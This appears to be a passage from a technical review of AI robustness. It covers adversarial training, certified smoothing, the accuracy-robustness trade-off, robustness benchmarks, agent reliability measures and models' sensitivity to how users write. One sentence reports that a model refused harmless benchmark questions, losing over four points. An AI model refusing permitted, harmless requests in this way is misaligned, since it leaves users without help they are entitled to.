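Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

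Adversarial training, the standard defence, works through the min-max formula in small steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct answers.
2. For each picture, calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and move all the pixels slightly in those directions.
3. If the altered picture now lies outside S, move it back to the nearest permitted one. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
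4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, still using the original answers. Then take the next batch and build new attacks, because the old ones exploited an earlier version of the model.

Training against a ten-round attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, since each round takes about as much as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered pictures.

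If the loss were small for every change in S, no permitted attack could succeed. But steps 2 and 3 find a strong attack that may not be the strongest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept finding similar losses. They conjectured that other attacks based on the same kind of calculation would not do much better. Their results are good evidence for this but don't prove it, and stronger attacks have broken many other defences that at first seemed to work.

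### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing does provide a proof. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, so that the runner-up has a probability of at most 1 − p. If p is above one half, the system's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

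radius = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case among classifiers that give the leading answer with probability p. This is a classifier that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size r towards the boundary reduces the probability of the leading answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least this probability, so the result holds for any network, however large or complicated.

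A radius of 0.64 is small. The attack on the linear model changed 10,000 pixels by 0.03 each, a distance of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. Spread evenly over the same pixels, a distance of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.0064 each, less than two brightness steps. More noise can give a larger radius but destroys more of the picture. On ImageNet, the best version for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 49% of pictures it was both correct and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reviews later work that extended the method to regions of other shapes and proved negative results about it.

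The system can only estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so it needs many runs per picture, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer sets in advance. As with robustness in general, the certificate guarantees the same answer, not a correct one. The system can compute a radius for any new picture without knowing the right answer, so certificates for single pictures remain valid after a distribution shift, though the 49% figure may not hold because it is an average over ImageNet.

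### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that robustness sometimes requires a loss of accuracy. In their example, the correct answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the answer 95% of the time. Many weak features are noisy numbers, each shifted very slightly towards the answer. Averaging 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise, so a shift of 0.03 is enough to give the right answer more than 99% of the time.

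An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each lean of 0.03 into an equal lean the other way, so the weak features indicate the wrong answer as reliably as they used to indicate the right one. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, so a model that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. To do better than 95% on unaltered data, a model has to use the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to the attack. The theorem limits accuracy under attack to p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error rate, where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. More data would not remove this limit, because it follows from the data distribution itself.

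The result depends on how Tsipras and colleagues built the example. The attacker can shift all the weak features at once, which reverses almost all the evidence for the correct answer without changing that answer, so no model can be both very accurate and robust in this example. This shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do in photographs. People seem to be a counterexample, because they recognise objects accurately and don't notice such small changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines also use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust model exists, current models may owe part of their scores to such features and would lose that part in robust training.

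The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training examples are scarce, but that this benefit shrinks and eventually reverses as the data grow. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of conflicts between ethical aims, describes the same pattern. Tocchetti and colleagues also mention work by Raghunathan and colleagues on linear regression, which examines how adversarial training affects ordinary error when some predictor has neither ordinary nor adversarial error. If accuracy falls in that setting, the cause must be the training or the limited data, because the task itself doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

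In another reply, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which raise accuracy as long as conditions stay the same. A method that discourages shortcuts therefore lowers the test score. The paper proposes judging models by their accuracy when conditions change and building them on the causes of the outcome, which remain predictive. This doesn't refute the theorem, and developers would still have to find out which features are causes. But it fits the camera example, where retraining lowered the score by 2.9 points on the test set and raised it by 4.8 in the service.

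The theorem is about attackers, and its conclusion doesn't apply to ordinary shifts in the data. Tocchetti and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, across a wide range of models and shifts.

Adversarial training can also widen gaps between groups. In studies reviewed by Tocchetti and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that it can introduce severe differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data, and Benz and colleagues found such differences between classes, the categories a model assigns. Benz and colleagues tried to correct the differences by reweighting the classes, but this reduced overall performance. A class such as "cat" is not a group of people, so these results don't directly establish harm to a particular population. However, the formula for adversarial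 training includes no protection for groups. It uses the worst change to each case but averages over all cases, so a large gain for the majority can outweigh a loss for a minority. Worst-group optimisation instead optimises for the group on which the model performs worst. A developer could combine the two methods, but would need a perturbation set and group labels.

However, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, also in that review, found that methods for certifying robustness to word substitutions made text classifiers fairer on two common measures. Combining these methods with methods for reducing bias improved both robustness and fairness. Whether robustness helps or harms a group may therefore depend on which input changes it covers and which method is used to achieve it.

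### Whether the perturbation set matches what people mean

Every guarantee against attacks covers a perturbation set, a mathematically defined set of changes to an input that approximates the changes people would say leave it the same. Mądry and colleagues chose a set meant to capture how similar images look, and left broader notions of similarity to future research. Tsipras and colleagues hold that the right set depends on the field of application.

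Pixel distance can be large when people see the same picture and small when the meaning changes. In a white picture 100 pixels high, a black line one pixel wide, running from top to bottom, might shift one pixel to the right when the camera moves. People would see the same picture, but 200 pixels would change completely, a distance of √200, or about 14, which is far outside a radius of 0.64. In a blurry photograph of a medicine label, the decimal point in "2.5 mg" might be a single grey pixel, 0.6 darker than its background. Erasing it would turn the dose into 25 mg at a distance of only 0.6. A model with a certified radius of 0.64 would have to give the same answer for both labels, so it would misread one of them. Experiments with human viewers can test how well a given set of allowed changes matches perception.

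Text has the same problem, because people write the rules for what counts as a realistic change to a sentence, and readers may disagree with those rules. Tocchetti and colleagues think no list of natural changes can be complete, since new ones can always arise. The blur, rotation and bad framing in blind people's product photographs are ordinary changes, but a small limit on pixel distance would exclude most of them.

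The best argument for narrow guarantees is that people can check them. Mądry and colleagues wanted researchers to state first which attacks a model should withstand, because a defence against known attacks leaves users unsure whether it will stop the next one. Cohen and colleagues point out that, without a proof, people can usually conclude only that a particular attack did not break a defence. A certificate makes the modifier, domain and tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's definition explicit, so a buyer can compare them with the changes the system will meet. For example, a hospital could image the same test object on its old and new scanners and measure the distance between the two pictures. If that distance exceeds the certified radius, the hospital knows before examining any patients that the certificate doesn't cover the change of scanner.

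## What benchmark tests measure and what they miss

A certificate covers only changes with a mathematical definition, such as those that keep an image within a set pixel distance of the original. For most other changes, researchers have to collect or create altered cases and count how often a model still gets them right. They began with image classifiers, the subject of most early robustness research.

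### Image tests

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test pictures at five levels of severity. Classifiers had become much more accurate on clean pictures since 2012, but corruption still reduced their accuracy by about as much. The same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made ImageNetV2 by collecting new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy on these undistorted pictures was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test pictures.

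WILDS, from 2021, collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or animal photographs from a new camera location. Models with standard training did substantially worse on data from the new hospitals and locations. RobustBench, a public ranking started in 2020, covers adversarial examples. Its organisers run the same strong attacks on every defence, because developers who tested their own defences had often overestimated their robustness.

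Models that do better on an ordinary test usually also do better after a shift in the data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy before and after the shift on variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlations held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. In such cases a buyer can use the ordinary test to choose between models. But accuracy may still be different after the shift, so the buyer has to measure it there to know how many mistakes to expect.

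The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tissue slides in WILDS. It also gives little help in choosing between models with nearly equal ordinary scores, such as the 1,000 eye-pressure predictors that D'Amour and colleagues built.

ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value as a test of unfamiliar conditions. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the web pictures in today's training data already contain common corruptions such as blur and JPEG compression. Recent models' scores on ImageNet-era tests are levelling off, and these scores can't show whether a model can handle new distortions or was just trained on the old ones. Li and colleagues therefore designed six kinds of distortion that should be new even to models trained on web pictures. These were a serious challenge for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, though the best models matched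 or beat the best human observers.

Whether a model learned about blur in training makes no difference to someone with a blurred photograph, but it matters for changes that were rare in the training data. Good results on standard distortions also don't guarantee good results on a practical task. An ImageNet classifier only has to choose a category such as "carton", whereas a blind person needs the brand and the flavour. In the study by Garg and colleagues, flawed photographs of products still caused many errors in 2025.

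RobustBench doesn't go out of date in the same way, because its attacks compute new perturbations for each model. Determined attackers still defeat many language model defences.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Benchmarks for agents usually report the share of tasks that agents complete in a single attempt. Two agents could both score 90% even if Agent A always fails the same 10% of tasks, while Agent B has a 10% chance of failing any task on each attempt.

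| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5: at least one success in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5: success in all five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent either always completes or always fails each task, and 0 if it completes every task half the time. Agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

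Agent A is easier to trust with a routine process, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to people. Agent B can fail on any task, including one it completed the day before. But Agent B is the better choice where checking is easy and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer who can run tests after each attempt will almost certainly get working code from Agent B within five tries, while Agent A will never solve one task in ten, however often it tries. So pass@5 is a sensible measure for that programmer, but it is misleading for an airline customer who gets one attempt.

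High consistency isn't always good, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Testers also need many runs per task to measure consistency accurately. With five runs per task, Agent B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because 59% of its tasks would succeed in all five runs by chance and count as perfectly consistent.

### How reliable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University included outcome consistency in a broader test of agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they derived twelve measures in four dimensions from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

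| Dimension | Main measures | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar costs each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | Reworded instructions, faulty tools, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
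| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | A language model reviews a record of the run |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. The team measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the failures. The combined measure uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1).

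The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests to an airline, such as changing a booking, while a language model plays the customer.

GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typing errors and abbreviations. One version began "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". To imitate technical trouble, the test software triggered faults such as timeouts in a fifth of the agent's tool calls. It also changed data formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

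Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an average can hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and their most frequent violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

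Outcome consistency remained low, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to reach a solution.

Almost all the models handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retried each faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore have left an error for the agent to handle.

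Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. A booking system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading may do no harm, whereas in open web research it can start a different search. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some tasks when rewording them, and agents would then have lost points for following the new wording.

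Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence tasks would hardly have raised most models' accuracy on the rest. Two of the agent teams Pan and colleagues studied send low-confidence responses to experts, which depends on discrimination, and discrimination has improved less than calibration.

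The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The team used only one agent design for each benchmark, and the companies have since released newer models. The robustness measure is relative, so a weak but stable agent can get a perfect score, as it can under Freiesleben and Grote's definition.

Agents that make mistakes can have the same accuracy and still fail in very different ways, so reliability needs its own measures. One objection is that these measures are redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that never makes a mistake is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that makes no mistakes, but reply that current agents are far from that point and that researchers keep designing harder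 benchmarks as models improve.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether it assists a person who checks its work or acts alone. According to *Key Findings*, Princeton University's summary of the study, moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output a person reviews. For unattended customer service, the team considers a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable.

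### Easy questions, sixteen attempts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured how consistently 18 newer models answer questions that most people can get right. It used 544 prompts, more than half of them with a picture. In one, the model must count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question (the seed) and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture. The correct answer may differ between variants, but the skill required and the difficulty should stay the same.

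The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. The researchers estimated it from six attempts per prompt. If c of the six are correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. They multiplied the results for the four prompts to get the family's score.

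This makes the measure very sensitive to single mistakes. Suppose a model answers three prompts correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six. It is correct on 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%. The fourth prompt gives C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family scores only 33%. With two mistakes on that prompt the score falls to 7%, and with three it is zero.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
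|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Their family scores have margins of error of four to six points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four points, although the questions were harmless.

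If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly over all attempts, its single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would give a family score of about 70% (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score was 92.4% because, much like Agent A, it tended to fail the same prompts every time. Four attempts at a prompt therefore raise its chance of at least one success by only 0.1 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna is more like Agent B and gains more than ten points from four attempts.

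Small changes to a question also affected whether models answered correctly. When one of the best 12 models failed within a family of four prompts, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Someone who tests a model on one version of a task may therefore conclude that it has a skill, then find that it fails on a near copy.

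Most of the remaining errors involved pictures. A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a higher reasoning setting raised the family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This is a problem for blind users, who often can't catch such errors.

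The scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models on a test panel, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had failed it at least once in four attempts. Variants had to pass a similar filter. The failure rate on ordinary simple questions is probably lower. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers did not select questions based on those models' own mistakes.

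The results also can't show that models are less dependable than people, because the researchers didn't have people answer the variants or repeat a question. There is therefore no human figure for family pass^4. Four people answered each seed once, without tools, and the researchers kept only the seeds that at least three of them solved. People were right 90.8% of the time on those seeds.

The exam results partly support the objection that reliability measures are redundant. Ranking the 18 models by single-attempt accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by family pass^4, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a model can't succeed 16 times in a row without being accurate, whereas Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. The objection seems stronger for short questions than for long tasks such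 as those in GAIA, where accuracy rose and reliability hardly changed. Even for short questions, users can't learn from a ranking how often the best model will fail.

### Inputs written as users write them

Many of these prompts are tidier than what people type. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect medical advice. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put all the text in capitals or lower case, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered the messages. The team recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

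A model may give different advice when the same message is rerun, so the team subtracted this variation from their results. The alterations changed advice about managing at home by a further 7.3 percentage points on average, ranging from 5.4 points for capital letters to 12.9 for a dramatic tone.

The changes often went in a dangerous direction. Models wrongly switched to recommending self-care about four points more often than on a rerun. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem. In a separate test, the team presented 1,333 exam-style cases in four formats, including a multi-turn conversation, and diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% in each. When messages contained extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

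A small language model, Llama 3 8B, changed the tone and gender and also classified the advice, so some of the shifts may reflect altered medical content or misread answers. A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), addresses the possibility of altered medical content. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues had three physicians judge each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The team then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the change of tone or gender.

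On these cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians' own accuracy barely changed. MedGemma-27B, which was among the least accurate models on the original messages, lost only 1.3. The physicians' stable advice makes it less likely that the rewording changed the medical facts, but doesn't rule it out, because a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same when details change. None of the five models is a current frontier model.

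The errors in the two studies also went in opposite directions. In the first, the alterations made models recommend less care, while in the second, the alterations strengthened a tendency to recommend unnecessary care. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and different sources of correct answers. But a hospital couldn't correct both kinds of error with a fixed rule, such as always moving the advice one step towards caution.

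People who write in a second language may get worse answers to the same request. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had another model grade the answers.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but when a request had poor organisation or a limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weaknesses. When a request scored one point higher on an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality, on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The difference for each aspect is modest, but it can add up for people who are weak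 in several, and they are often the ones who most need help with their English.

The content of the requests may explain part of this gap. The lowest level for "content" describes ideas that are vague or off topic, and a vague request gives any assistant less information. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meaning, the more fluent ones still generally got better answers. The automatic grades agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.55).

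Studies of typing errors disagree about whether larger models cope better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates slips on the keyboard layouts of different languages and finds that performance drops noticeably in both small and large models. In the French tests of *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), keyboard errors reduced performance the most. Larger models kept more of their accuracy under heavy alteration, but their Brier scores did not consistently improve with size. A larger model may therefore answer more garbled questions correctly without its confidence becoming a better guide to when it is wrong.

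Real messages often combine several of these features. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tested second-language English and typing errors separately and together on four models. On questions with fixed answers, the drop in performance from both together was usually close to the sum of the separate drops, or smaller. On open-ended tasks the pattern varied with the model and the grading method, so developers can't rely on adding up the results of separate tests.

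Dialect is another concern. *The Medium is the Message* cites research in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. A model could therefore treat a speaker worse even if it interpreted the message correctly, and a comprehension test would not detect this.

In nearly all of these studies, software produced the altered messages. Researchers can therefore compare two versions of the same request, which is rarely possible with messages from real users. But the altered versions contain the errors that researchers thought of, in proportions they chose.

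### Wrong answer keys, contamination and unsuitable tests

A benchmark can mislead even if the model and the inputs are realistic, because the answer key may be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong expected results or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly on this verified set.

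Wrong answer keys distort some measures more than others. An agent might solve all 50 tasks on every run and report 95% confidence each time. If the key is wrong for ten tasks, the agent's measured accuracy is 80%, and it looks overconfident by 15 points although it made no mistakes. Its outcome consistency is still 1, because the same ten tasks count as failures on every run. The results on the verified tasks fit this pattern. Predictability improved the most, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

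New benchmarks also contain faulty questions before anyone cleans them. Kelly and colleagues had 251 question families left after checking that people could solve the questions. An audit then removed 115 of them, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous questions, variants that changed the task, and wrong answers in the key. The tested models' outputs helped guide the audit. This is efficient, but it is more likely to catch a wrong key that differs from the models' answers than one that matches a common model error.

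A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong, it flagged only about 3% as possibly correct or defensible. Grading errors therefore don't explain most of the failures, although the grader and the reviewer both come from companies whose models took the exam.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Agents with web access may also find the answers to a published benchmark online. Neither problem is visible in the score, and both can make a model look more robust than it will be on a customer's own documents.

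ImageNetV2 was partly a check for a related problem, since researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet test pictures for years. If they had only fitted their models to those pictures, progress on the old test should have shrunk or disappeared on the new one. Instead, improvements on the old pictures came with even larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, so a lower score on a new test doesn't prove contamination.

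Keeping questions secret reduces the risk. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the rest private. The public sample ranks models almost exactly as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors in the private answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, for example by renaming fields or injecting different faults. Each new version needs a correct answer, so this works best where software can compute one.

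A test with a correct answer key and no contamination may still measure the wrong thing. MIT News quotes Gourabathina as saying that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions but then use them for different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers. *Sense and Sensitivity* cites a study by Bedi and colleagues in which replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" substantially reduced accuracy. The medical problems had not changed, so part of the original score probably depended on recognising a familiar answer.

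Legal benchmarks may have a similar weakness. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that models will do much worse for people without a lawyer than for lawyers, who turn a client's story into a clear legal question before using the model. The prediction is based partly on 2023 research in which small changes such as typing errors reduced performance by roughly 20% to 33%. That research tested much older models on general rather than legal tasks, so it can't show how large the gap is today. Measuring the gap would require questions that people without lawyers wrote themselves, without removing irrelevant details or adding missing facts.

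## Comparisons of machine errors with human judgement

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a person would have got the same cases right, or whether users could have foreseen the errors. To find out, researchers give people and models the same tasks, or ask people to predict how well a model will do.

### People and networks on distorted images

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed distorted photographs to people and to three image classifiers. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. The short exposure made the comparison fairer, because the networks processed each picture in a single pass. People coped better than the networks with almost every distortion. Training a network on one kind of distortion could raise its accuracy on that kind above the human level,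 but did little for its accuracy on other kinds, even those that people would see as similar.

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. In later work, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with the rate expected by chance. Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If the actual figure is 84%, their error consistency is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

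By 2021, the best networks matched or beat people on most of these distortions, but they still made different errors from people. Some of these networks had learned from hundreds of times more pictures. The best newer models later did as well against people on the distortions in LAION-C.

People remain far ahead of models on some other visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, and each scored at least 94%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the problems and none in 11 of the 17 task types. Newer models may do better, but these six were already strong on many other benchmarks. Someone who sees a model identify a badly blurred object could easily assume that it can also count tangled loops.

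### Turning human tolerance into a requirement

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human vision to decide how much distortion an image classifier should withstand. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, they measured the domain instead of letting the developer choose it. For a system that recognises cars in frosty conditions, the method works as follows:

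1. Choose a change that could cause an accident. The team used a checklist of hazards for computer vision and selected eight changes, including frost, blur and brightness.
2. Add different amounts of artificial frost to photographs, and measure how much each picture has changed visually. The scale runs from 0, for a change that is invisible or improves the picture, to 1. It is based on a measure of image quality that agrees well with human opinion. Pixel distance would be less suitable, because brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car while brightening a pale one can hide it.
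3. Show people the original and frosted pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and ask whether they contain a car. About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. Five people labelled each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
4. Sort the pictures by visual change and find the point where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this limit was 0.84.
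5. Write the requirement. For any frost with a visual change of up to 0.84, the model must be at least as accurate as on the original pictures.
6. Test the model on random samples of original and frosted pictures within the limit. It passes if the results show with 95% confidence that its accuracy has not fallen.

A second requirement is that the model gives the same answer before and after the change. People's answers stayed stable up to a visual change of 0.91. Developers can test this requirement without knowing the correct answers, so they can use unlabelled pictures from the setting where the system is used.

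None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some missed narrowly. With frost, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy on the easy task of telling whether a picture shows a car fell from 99.57% to 99.07%. The second requirement, that a model keep its answers the same, also revealed a weakness that accuracy did not show. One model ranked second of seven on JPEG compression in a standard benchmark but last on this requirement.

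The limit depends partly on the size of the experiment. A larger one would detect smaller drops in human accuracy, which would lower the limit and make the requirement easier to meet even though people's eyesight had not changed. A fixed acceptable loss, such as two percentage points, would avoid this. The limit also depends on the pictures. For frost on the small, blurry images of the CIFAR-10 collection, it was only 0.61, so a carmaker would need human data for pictures like those from its own cameras. Drivers also usually have more than 200 milliseconds to look, so they might cope with more frost than the participants did.

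### A ceiling for scores under attack

Tests with adversarial examples assume the attack never changes the right answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this assumption on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories such as horse and ship. The attacks could change each pixel by up to eight of 255 brightness steps. Their best model classified 73.7% of the 10,000 attacked test pictures correctly, a record at the time.

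Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the model had got wrong. The three people averaged about 64% correct. If they had also labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.5%. The team had separately trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and extrapolated from the results that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

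The team classed 727 pictures as invalid because too few labellers recognised the original object. In 39% of these, the attack led most labellers to choose the same wrong category as the model. To score 100%, a model would have to give the original label, such as "horse", even when people see a different animal. The sensible ceiling for this test is therefore around 90%, which puts the best model about 17 points below the ceiling, rather than 26 points below 100%. Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, which again leaves a gap of 17 points.

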